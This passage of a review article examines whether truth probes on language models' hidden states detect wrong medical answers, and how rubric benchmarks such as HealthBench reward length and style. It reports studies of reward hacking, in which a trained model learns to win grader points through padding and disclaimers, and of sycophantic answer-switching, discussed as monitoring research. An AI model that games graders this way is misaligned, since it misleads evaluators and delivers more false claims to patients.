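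The paper acknowledges that typos and inverted word order are artificial. The registers in the medical study are closer to what a clinical system would receive, and the average loss from textbook prose to the other three was 0.095. When a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrote 100 of the questions, the loss was 0.079. When Mishra and colleagues removed questions whose wrong answers had changed too much in the rewriting, the average loss changed by at most 0.0023. They conclude that the truth direction is largely robust to writing style.

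That conclusion depends on the choice of layer. For each register, the researchers scored the textbook-trained probes from every second layer on that register's test answers and reported the highest score. This inflates the scores most in the unfamiliar registers, where the layer that works best on textbook prose may work badly. A hospital would have to pick a layer in advance. When the researchers chose the layer using only textbook prose, the average loss grew from 0.095 to 0.160, and the average AUROC on the other three registers fell to about 0.62. For Gemma-2-2B, the loss grew from 0.064 to 0.177.

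The paper also reports results for probes trained and tested on the same register, a method close to that of *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*.

| Register (average AUROC, four models) | Trained on textbook prose | Trained on the same register |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook prose | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Patient's message | 0.728 | 0.790 |
| Casual internet style | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.684 |

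The loss on patients' messages came entirely from the probe's training, because a probe trained on such messages did as well on them as a textbook probe does on textbook prose. Clinical notes still scored 0.096 lower. The model's hidden states seem to separate right from wrong answers less clearly for notes, possibly because notes are so short and abbreviated. Notes also had the highest perplexity of the four registers, 62 compared with 8.6 for textbook prose, and the order of the registers by perplexity matched their order by loss. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both found a signal that weakens as text becomes less typical. In the medical study, the decline was moderate.

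### Instructions and tasks that need calculation

The words around a statement can change the truth direction too. Poulis and colleagues trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. At some layers, a probe trained on bare statements lost much of its accuracy when the question was added. However, the question helped probes trained on arithmetic with two operations transfer to facts about cities. Their average AUROC was 0.96 with the question, but they transferred weakly without it.

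In the medical study, the model was always asked whether the answer was correct, so the AUROCs may not apply to a monitor used on a chatbot's ordinary replies.

Probes are also less reliable on statements that require calculation. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single facts worked on statements that joined two facts, but they failed when the model had to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three.

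The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could solve them, so the signal may be weak partly because the model didn't know the answers. The result still matters for drug doses, because checking a dose can require calculation. Deciding whether 320 mg of meropenem a day is right for a 10 kg child takes multiplication as well as a fact about the drug. A probe trained on statements about which drug treats which disease has not been trained on any that require multiplication.

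### Other specialties and other exams

A medical probe might learn the vocabulary of cardiology and work poorly in neurology. To test for this, Mishra and colleagues used the 351 questions for which they had a specialty label, trained probes on seven specialties and tested them on the other eight. Over five random divisions, the average AUROC fell only from 0.784 to 0.753, which suggests that the probes don't depend mainly on the vocabulary of particular specialties.

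The probes' performance varied by specialty, with average AUROC ranging from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology. The researchers suggest this is because kidney disease has distinctive terms, such as creatinine, while rheumatology shares symptoms like fatigue and joint pain with other fields. Probes did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones, but this result needs repeating because it comes from only 38 questions, identified with a keyword list.

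When moved to another exam without retraining, the probes lost 0.12 on MMLU-medical and 0.21 on MedMCQA, where they averaged 0.561. These losses use the layer that was best on textbook MedQA, so the comparable loss for a change of writing style is 0.160, not 0.095. Changing the writing style therefore reduced the probes' performance more than moving to MMLU-medical did, but less than moving to MedMCQA.

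MedMCQA questions are terse, while MedQA questions are usually case histories. To test whether this difference explained the failure, Mishra and colleagues had Claude expand 100 MedMCQA questions into case histories without changing the answers. For example, "Concentric teeth bite mark on forearm, what to do next?" became a case history of a 28-year-old woman in an emergency department. The probes scored 0.559 on the expanded questions and 0.561 on the original MedMCQA set, so question format was not the cause. Probes can also find a signal in MedMCQA's content. When the researchers rewrote 100 of its questions and answers in textbook prose and trained new probes on them, the probes averaged 0.766 on held-out questions. By elimination, the researchers attribute the failure to how MedMCQA's items are constructed, most plausibly the wrong options.

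The researchers' data suggest another contributor. When Claude also rewrote the answers to those 100 questions, the MedQA probes scored 0.727, close to their usual level. The rewriting may have restored cues that the probes had learned from Claude's style, including the extra length of correct answers. The researchers argue that length doesn't affect any of their comparisons because the same procedure produced all the inputs. But the comparisons between exams used rewritten answers for MedQA and the original wording for MMLU and MedMCQA.

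Probes trained and tested on the original MedQA options averaged 0.653, and probes trained on rewritten answers averaged 0.65 on MMLU-medical. The apparent loss of 0.12 is therefore about the same as the drop on MedQA itself when its answers go back to their original wording, and it may have little to do with the change of exam. After this rough adjustment, MedMCQA would still be about 0.09 lower. The probes were trained differently, so only a new experiment could show how much of the loss comes from the change of exam.

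The Reddit questions avoid the length problem because their true and false claims have almost the same number of words. Claude made each false claim by slightly editing a correct one from a doctor's reply, such as by adding "not" or swapping the drug. The AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, close to their scores on patients' messages that Claude had written. For Gemma-2-2B it was 0.542, which chance could explain. The two larger models evidently still carry a signal of truth when real patients wrote the questions. This evidence is weak, though, because the set has only 84 questions and the researchers again used the test data to choose the best layer.

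### Asking the model, and reading the score as a probability

A probe that detects truth may still be unnecessary if asking the model works as well. P(True), the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked, requires no training data or access to hidden states. Averaged over the four registers, the probe of Mishra and colleagues beat P(True) by 0.05 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.04 for Gemma-3-4B, but the two were within 0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. P(True) also lost less when the register changed (0.063, compared with 0.095 for the probe).

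The two methods may have tied because they draw on the same computation. The probe read the hidden state just after the model had received a question about correctness, when the model was about to answer yes or no. The probe did better than two other measures that use only the model's output. It beat self-consistency, the share of repeated answers that agree with the first, by 0.06 to 0.11, and the model's average uncertainty about its next token by 0.13 to 0.31.

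The researchers also tried to correct the probe's poor calibration with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert scores into probabilities. This reduced the average gap from 0.34 to 0.135, but only one of the 16 combinations of model and register had a gap of 0.05 or less.

Scaling can't correct a wrong ranking. On one question about p-values, the probe scored the wrong answer 1.000 and the correct answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these scores to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still rank the wrong answer higher.

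### One truth direction or several

Some probes transfer between unrelated topics, as Marks and Tegmark's did, while others fail when "not" is added to a sentence. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both findings can be right. In their account, the hidden states contain some directions that separate true from false in every domain, others that work in several domains, and others that work in only one. A probe trained on a single domain combines these directions.

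Researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they were barely better than chance on sycophantic answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect sycophantic answers, the researchers asked the model a science or maths question, then asked it again with a biography of a user who had a relevant doctorate and preferred another answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched. Patients also tell chatbots what they believe, so a probe trained on plain medical facts could miss errors the model makes by agreeing with them. The study had no medical data, so nobody has confirmed this.

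When the researchers trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on every one, including sycophancy. They take this as evidence that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But they tested the joint probe only on domains included in its training data. It could be a combination of several narrow directions, as they acknowledge, and it might still fail on a new kind of falsehood.

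Their study also offers a way to predict when a probe will transfer. The usual measure of similarity between two directions a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, but this counts every entry of the hidden state equally, including thousands that hardly vary. They weight it by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Suppose a is (1, 1) and b is (1, −1). They are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the first entry has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is not very surprising, because the weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements.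 A high value therefore means that a probe trained on another dataset ranks those statements much as a probe trained on them would. The measure is a useful diagnostic, but it needs labelled data from the new domain and doesn't explain why the rankings agree.

Truth directions can also shift depending on how researchers label statements. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied this in 16 open models in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, using statements about cities, drug indications and word meanings. They trained the sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else, including statements neither true nor false. Then they relabelled some of the "neither" statements as true, retrained the probe and counted how many of its judgments changed.

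Relabelling statements with invented names, such as "Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers", changed up to 40% of judgments, with the largest change for word meanings. Relabelling statements from well-known fiction changed at most 8.2%. Dies and colleagues conclude that stability depends on how familiar the content is to the model. But the names from fiction also had different letter patterns from real names, which may have made the two easier for the probe to separate.

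The 40% figure is probably a poor guide to medicine. For word meanings, relabelling 3,500 invented statements as true more than doubled the "true" class, which had held 2,469 statements. For drug indications, there were 1,000 invented statements and 2,961 true ones, so the same relabelling changed the training data far less.

### What a probe must pass

None of these checks is sufficient alone, and a probe can pass several of them while detecting something other than truth. The medical probes of Mishra and colleagues pass the test on new specialties and do poorly on MedMCQA, and they have not faced a controlled test of negation or likelihood. Before treating a probe's AUROC as a measure of representation quality, researchers should show that:

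- it clearly beats probes trained on shuffled labels, with the same rule for choosing the layer, and a classifier that sees only the length of the answer;
- it ranks true negations above false ones;
- it ranks improbable true statements above probable false ones;
- it keeps most of its AUROC across registers at a layer and with a prompt that the researchers fixed before testing;
- it works on topics absent from training, and on a dataset whose wrong answers other people wrote, in their original wording.

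## Scoring medical answers, and how length and style move the score

Testing whether representation quality predicts answer quality also requires a way to score the answers. Four common measures are accuracy on multiple-choice exams, the share of a reply's claims that are supported, physicians' ratings, and rubric scores. Each misses some aspect of quality, and some rise when a model simply writes more.

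### Exam accuracy

Multiple-choice exams are easy to grade. The usual sources are MedQA, whose answer key contains some errors, and MedMCQA, which has over 194,000 questions in 21 specialties. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who work for Synduct, a company that develops a medical assistant, argue in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* that exams with fixed options don't test whether a model notices missing context, behaves safely or communicates clearly. In Synduct's own evaluations, its assistant answered 95.4% of US licensing questions correctly but scored 0.68 out of 1 on a difficult set of open-ended conversations. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the assistant clearly lost points in the conversations despite its high exam score.

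A more immediate problem for comparing models is that strong models now score too close together. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 319 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines. The worst model got 311 right and the best got 318. A gap of at most seven questions is too small to show whether models with clearer truth representations answer better.

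The same ten models' scores varied much more on open-ended cases. They earned 29% to 66% of the available points when a case stated the clinical question and supplied the necessary data, and 18% to 45% when they received a real laboratory report and had to identify the problem themselves. Zhao and colleagues caution that the formats and grading also differed, so difficulty alone does not explain the drop.

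### Supported claims and physicians' ratings

Another approach is to divide a reply into separate claims, check each against a reliable source, and report the share the source supports. Of the four measures, this is the closest match for a truth probe. Obeso and colleagues used a narrower version of it when they labeled fabricated names, dates and citations.

The share of supported claims does not measure omissions, so a reply containing only "see a doctor" can score 100%. Padding also raises the share. If eight of a reply's ten claims are supported, adding ten obvious truths raises the share from 80% to 90%, even though the two unsupported claims remain.

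Physicians can weigh omissions, errors and tone together, but their time is expensive and they often disagree. In a study of 34 models by Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, two radiologists and a senior trainee rated how much harm each wrong answer to a radiology question could cause: low, moderate or high. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

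κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters' observed agreement was 0.35 and chance agreement was 0.34, so kappa was about 0.02. The study also reports that 72% of the errors were of moderate or high severity, but that figure means little because the raters agreed about as often as they would by chance.

Physicians agree more when the question is narrower. Zhao and colleagues asked three senior physicians whether replies met specific criteria, such as identifying an abnormal result. Comparing each physician with a reference based on the other two gave an average kappa of 0.81. Agreement was lower on whether a reply had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, with individual physicians' kappas ranging from 0.48 to 0.69. The two studies asked about different things, so they don't prove that narrower questions caused the higher agreement, but better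 agreement is the main reason for using rubrics.

### How HealthBench calculates a score

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench, a rubric benchmark for medical conversations, in 2025. As Ravichandran and colleagues describe it, it contains 5,000 conversations with members of the public and health professionals, each ending in a message the model must answer. Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation. Each criterion is worth from −10 to +10 points and belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following.

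A second language model grades the reply by marking each criterion as met or not met. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the reply has the fault. The score is:

score = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ₊ wₖ

Here wₖ is the number of points for criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. The numerator includes penalties, but the denominator, marked with a plus, includes only criteria with positive points. Reported scores lie between 0 and 1, so a negative result becomes 0.

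Suppose a patient asks about a missed dose of the HIV drug Biktarvy. An invented rubric might give +7 for stating the 18-hour window, +5 for warning against a double dose, +3 for suggesting the patient ask a pharmacist, and −6 for a false claim about the drug. The maximum score is 15 points, so a reply that states the window, warns against doubling and makes a false claim scores (7 + 5 − 6)/15, or 0.40. Adding "Ask your pharmacist if you are unsure" raises the score to 9/15, or 0.60. This routine sentence offsets half of the penalty for the false claim, even though the claim is still in the reply.

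Other benchmarks score the same kind of criteria by different rules. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives points for avoiding a fault and adds those points to the total available. Zhao and colleagues give a reply no points if it makes a safety-critical error. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a legal answer as correct only if it meets every criterion and its cited sources pass a check. The table applies each rule to the Biktarvy reply, treating the false claim as safety-critical.

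| Scoring rule | Original reply | Pharmacist sentence added | False claim removed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Drozdov and colleagues | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The choice of scoring rule can change the conclusion. In the legal benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available points but got only 42.9% of its answers fully right. Partial credit rewards a model for including most of what a good answer contains, while the stricter rules come closer to measuring whether someone could safely act on the answer.

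### Whether the grader agrees with physicians

Simple agreement between a grader and physicians can be misleading. If replies meet only 10% of the criteria, a grader that always says "not met" is right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often use macro-F1, which calculates an F1 score separately for "met" and "not met" and averages the two:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of times the grader chose that label correctly, FP the number it chose it wrongly, and FN the number it should have chosen it but didn't. The grader that always says "not met" has an F1 of 0.95 for that label and 0 for "met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

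Mahmoud and colleagues compared grading by five language models with about 3,200 judgments by medical experts, and measured a macro-F1 of 0.76 for GPT-4o-mini and between 0.80 and 0.81 for the four stronger models. They note that the stronger models fall within the range of agreement between human graders reported for HealthBench. This is indirect evidence about HealthBench, because they used different criteria and did not test GPT-4.1, which graded their own HealthBench runs.

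The automated grader of Zhao and colleagues did better, with a macro-F1 of 0.930 against the majority vote of three physicians. Individual physicians averaged 0.904 against a reference based on their colleagues' judgments. But every reply in this test came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and concerned laboratory reports. A grader could agree well with physicians on these replies and still overrate a model that writes differently.

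### Longer replies and higher scores

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by giving 406 open-ended cases to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, with instructions to write a concise, an ordinary or a detailed interpretation. The median reply grew from about 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen. Scores rose with length for both models, by an average of 0.058 per 1,000 characters.

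An effect of this size can change a ranking. On the cases that stated the clinical question, the models in second and fourth place scored 0.453 and 0.442. At the average rate, about 190 extra characters would close that gap. The replies were in Chinese, so 190 characters is a few sentences.

In the legal benchmark, models that wrote longer answers also tended to get more of them fully right. The rank correlation across 13 models was about 0.7, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. Drozdov and colleagues attribute this mainly to capability. GPT-5.5 came second in accuracy with answers of about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third with about 2,320. The lawyers' reference answers averaged 536 words. These comparisons can't separate length from knowledge, because the models differed in both. Any comparison between models' truth representations and their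 rubric scores has the same problem, unless researchers control for style statistically.

Length had almost no relation to correctness in the radiology study. When the models answered without outside evidence, the median length was 280 tokens for correct replies and 256 for wrong ones. When they had a report of retrieved evidence, the medians were 660 for correct replies and 668 for wrong ones. The study's effect sizes correspond to AUROCs of 0.52 without the report and 0.50 with it for predicting correctness from length alone.

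Length probably affected scores less here than in the open-ended benchmarks, where a longer reply has more chances to meet a grading criterion. Multiple-choice replies are graded only on the chosen option, though exam accuracy covers less of what makes a reply useful.

### Training a model to earn rubric points

The effect of length becomes more serious when developers train models on rubric scores. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model's score can then rise without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

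Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts in two runs. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies in one run, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B graded them in the other. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the training grader had just started to mark as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these judgments at first and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, it unanimously rejected between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

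GPT-4o-mini often gave full credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred claims the reply didn't make, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact fact. Before training, it had agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria, so a grader that is fairly accurate on ordinary replies can become much less reliable once a model has trained against it.

The two runs differed in the same way on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The original model scored 0.214. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. On the researchers' own medical prompts, replies became 4.1 times as long in the GPT-4o-mini run and 2.8 times as long in the GPT-OSS-120B run. The model whose replies grew more ended with the lower HealthBench score, so longer replies do not automatically score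 higher.

A better grader did not solve the whole problem. The panel preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The table shows how the panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed after training.

| Quality | Researchers' medical prompts | HealthBench |
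|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly reward what a reply includes. In their training rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that a reply meets by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to correctness or avoiding unwanted content. The split in HealthBench was more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%, which may explain why the decline there was smaller.

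The judgments without a rubric were not neutral either. The judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate reply. They also rated conciseness before giving an overall score. These priorities are reasonable in medicine, but different instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the original model. All the judges were language models, and physicians might have preferred different answers.

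### Useful content or padding

A longer reply may deserve its higher score. Ravichandran and colleagues give a HealthBench example in which a clinician describes a haemophilia patient with a joint bleed and falling blood pressure. A reply gains 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for specifying the dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it fails to direct the user to emergency help. Synduct's assistant mentioned fluids but neither called for help nor gave the dose, so it scored −3 out of 25, which counts as 0. One opening sentence telling the clinician to call the rapid response team would have raised the score to 17/25, or 0.68. That sentence could save the patient's life, so a measure that ignored it would be worse.

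The same may be true of some of the detail Zhao and colleagues got by asking for longer replies. Physicians wrote the criteria, so each additional point normally reflects something a physician wanted to see. Asking for detail could have led the models to do a calculation or recommend a follow-up test they would otherwise have skipped. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate combines the effects of length and content.

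Other evidence suggests that the answers were padded. Drozdov and colleagues read the models' answers to the benchmark's public questions and found that the extra length came mostly from headings, background and explanations of undisputed points. They read answers to at most five questions, but the lawyers' much shorter reference answers also show that a complete answer did not need so many words.

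Mahmoud and colleagues compared replies to the same medical prompts at different stages of training. As replies met more of the criteria for including content, they contained more claims (correlation 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), while the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The correlations on HealthBench were weaker but followed the same pattern. A measure based on the share of supported claims would therefore show little change in accuracy, even though readers of longer replies would see more false claims. The number of errors may matter more than their share when a reply gives a drug dose.

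Stylistic habits can also raise a score. After training, replies met 60.4% of the criteria for safety disclaimers on the researchers' medical prompts, up from 25.6%. Such criteria make up 18.6% of the weight in HealthBench, so a model that routinely advises seeing a doctor gains points that may have little to do with medical knowledge. That advice helps someone with chest pain but adds little for a physician asking about a drug interaction.

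In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, some criteria required the reply to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. The models averaged 0.165 on criteria for matching a case to evidence and 0.366 on criteria for applying the evidence. A model could reach the right conclusion and still lose points for not citing a guideline. Citations help clinicians check an answer, but the score partly reflects whether a model cites sources without being asked.

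If models with clearer truth representations also give longer replies with more disclaimers, they would score higher on many rubrics even while making as many medical errors as other models. A truth probe could also identify every false sentence and still predict rubric scores poorly, because omissions account for many of the lost points.

### Adjusting scores for length

One response is to estimate how much the score rises with length and subtract that amount from longer replies. Zhao and colleagues based their method partly on HealthBench Professional, a 2026 OpenAI benchmark that estimates the relationship by prompting for different levels of detail. Their adjusted score is:

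S_adj = max(0, S − β(L − L₀))

S is the original score and L is the reply's length in characters. The reference length L₀ is the median length of all ten models' ordinary replies, which is 1,151 characters for cases that stated the question and 1,730 for laboratory reports. The rate β is 0.0000575 per character, the average from the experiment with three levels of detail. Replies with a safety-critical error stay at zero.

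Suppose two models answer a case that states the question. One writes 2,151 characters and scores 0.60, while the other writes 651 characters and scores 0.50. The first answer is 1,000 characters over the reference length, so it loses 0.058 and ends at 0.54. The second is 500 characters under, so it gains 0.029 and ends at 0.53. The adjustment shrinks the gap from 0.10 to about 0.01.

The adjustment changed the rankings little. On laboratory reports, all ten models kept their places. On cases that stated the question, the rank correlation between the original and adjusted scores was 0.93. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. Length therefore did not explain most of the differences between models in this benchmark, but it changed the outcome of some close comparisons.

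The correction depends on which model's replies researchers use to estimate β. On cases that stated the question, the estimated rise in score per 1,000 characters was 0.079 for DeepSeek and 0.042 for Qwen. A correction based on DeepSeek alone would penalise long replies almost twice as heavily as one based on Qwen. Zhao and colleagues applied the average to all ten models, including eight for which they had not measured the effect of length. They describe the result as a sensitivity analysis that does not remove the influence of length.

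The formula also cannot distinguish useful detail from repetition. Two replies of equal length lose the same amount, even if one includes a necessary dose calculation and the other a second disclaimer. Short replies get an unearned bonus. A nearly empty reply to a laboratory report would receive about 0.10 if it triggered no safety-critical error, more than half the weakest model's unadjusted score. Because the formula uses only character count, it does not correct for tone, formatting or a habit of citing guidelines.

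A cleaner experiment would keep the medical claims fixed and change only the presentation. Researchers could shorten a long reply without removing any claims, or lengthen a short one without adding any, and have physicians confirm that the content was the same. Any change in the grader's score would then come from style. The experiments with detailed prompts and rubric training changed style and content together, so they show that scores vary with length but not how much of that variation is undeserved.

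## Testing whether the signal picks out a model's wrong answers

Researchers usually train and test truth probes on sentences that the probed model did not write. Mishra and colleagues, for example, used exam options that a second model had reworded. Monitoring a medical assistant is harder because the probe must judge claims that the assistant has just produced, and the assistant often gave the false ones a high probability. The within-model question is whether a probe can still separate these false claims from correct ones. A practical monitor should also do this better than simpler methods that don't use hidden states.

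### How the test works

Researchers first fix the probe's layer, token position and weights. They then give the model new questions and record its answers and the hidden states that produced them. They label each answer right or wrong using a human grader, an answer key or a second model, without using the probe's score. The probe and every rival method score the same answers, and researchers compute each method's AUROC with the wrong answers as the positive cases.

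AUROC covers every alarm threshold, including many that no clinic would accept, so researchers also report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. Suppose a model gives 200 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and researchers set the threshold so that the probe flags 20 of the right answers, a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the probe also flags 30 of the wrong answers, its recall at that rate is 60%.

A probe can score well without detecting errors. If a model does worse on cardiology than on dermatology, a probe that only detects cardiology questions will still rank wrong answers above right ones on average. Testing within one subject reduces this problem. A stricter test is to have the model answer the same question several times and compare its right answers with its wrong ones, so that the difficulty of the question is the same for both.

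### Cheaper ways to spot a doubtful answer

The simplest rival is token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary, and p(v) is its probability. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. Entropy takes almost no extra computation because the model computes these probabilities anyway. But entropy is also high when a model splits its probability between "twice a day" and "every twelve hours", which mean the same thing.

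Repeated sampling avoids part of this problem by asking the question several times and counting how many answers agree. Semantic entropy refines the count. A second model groups the answers by meaning, and the formula above then uses the share of answers in each group in place of token probabilities. Suppose that six of ten answers tell a patient to take a drug every twelve hours, three say every eight hours and one says once a day. The semantic entropy is:

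−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90

Semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed in meaning, even if their wording differed. It would also be 0 if all ten gave the same wrong interval, so the method can't detect consistent errors. It is also slow, since it needs ten extra answers and a second model to compare them. P(True) needs only one extra question to the model, and a linear probe, once trained, takes even less computation.

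### Predicting an error before the answer exists

A probe that worked at the end of the question could help stop a bad answer before the model started writing it. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested such a probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model open-ended trivia questions, marked its answers, and computed the difference-of-means direction between the questions it got right and those it got wrong. They then applied this direction, without retraining, to five other sets of questions.

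They compared the probe with two alternatives. One was the confidence the model stated when asked, from 0% to 100%. The other was a classifier that received only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, so it could learn which questions are hard but had no access to the tested model's hidden states. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

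| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same source as the training data) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
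| School maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, a text classifier given the question predicted errors better than the probe did for five of the six models. Much of what a probe detects before the model answers may therefore be the question's difficulty, which can be detected without hidden states. On new factual topics, the probe usually did better than the text classifier, which suggests that it also detects something about what the particular model has learned. The models' stated confidence was mostly a poor predictor of errors, though for the 70-billion-parameter model it reached 0.91 on simple sums and beat the probe.

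The probe transferred well to questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?" and failed only on word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions, but the division may instead be between questions that take one step and questions that take several. A model can recall a birth year by the time it has processed the question, but it still has to work out the answer to a word problem. The failure is also partly due to poor transfer between datasets, because directions learned separately from each dataset gave reasonable results on that dataset.

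The direction may represent confidence more than correctness. Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions despite instructions to answer, and those questions had the lowest scores. Mistral 7B gave the writer A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and this was among its highest-scoring errors. A probe applied only to the question cannot detect this kind of error.

The probe worked reasonably well with as few as 160 marked answers, and 2,560 gave the same performance as the full set of about 48,500, so labels were not the main obstacle. A hospital could mark a few hundred short answers if its questions were as easy to grade as trivia.

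### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

Methods that use a model's output rather than its internal representations should do worst when the model confidently repeats a popular mistake, because entropy is low, repeated answers agree, and the model answers "true" when asked to check itself. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Confidence Manifold* with TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Across four models, linear probes of the internal representations had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for P(True), which is based on the model's check of its own answer, and 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy.

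The advantage disappeared on ordinary questions. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three datasets of science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. A simple probe that compared each hidden state with the average "correct" and "incorrect" states scored 0.91 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues therefore do not claim that internal signals are generally better than outputs. This is consistent with the results of Mishra and colleagues, whose probe and P(True) nearly tied in their two larger models.

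The result on misconceptions also doesn't show whether a probe catches errors that a model makes on its own, because Cho and colleagues gave the models ready-made right and wrong answers. The probe also learned from labels marking which popular beliefs are false, so it may have learned to recognise the typical form of a misconception. That ability would carry over to new TruthfulQA questions even if the probe had learned nothing general about truth.

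Their transfer tests make this possibility hard to dismiss. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored 0.39 to 0.66 on the three ordinary datasets, often close to chance. When the researchers trained probes on several datasets and tested them on one they had left out, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. Answer length is a less likely explanation, because a probe given only the length scored 0.54.

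*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that probes often did better than a model's outputs because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, rather than because they were confidently right more often. Some researchers had taken disagreement between probes and outputs as a sign that models lie, meaning that they represent the right answer and write another, but the paper found that this was often the wrong explanation. In other cases, probes and outputs did well on different questions, so combining them improved accuracy. That gives developers a reason to use a probe alongside P(True) even when neither is clearly better.

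### Answers to medical exam questions

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tested probes on Qwen3 models' own answers to MedQA questions, using 8,000 answers for training and 1,273 for testing. They tested an ordinary linear probe and a version that adds a few vectors to the model's input. Training adjusts these vectors and the probe's weights but not the model's own parameters. With ten added vectors and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this version has about 45,000 trainable parameters, compared with about 4,100 for a linear probe.

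| Model size | Linear probe (AUROC) | With inserted vectors | 95% interval for the difference |
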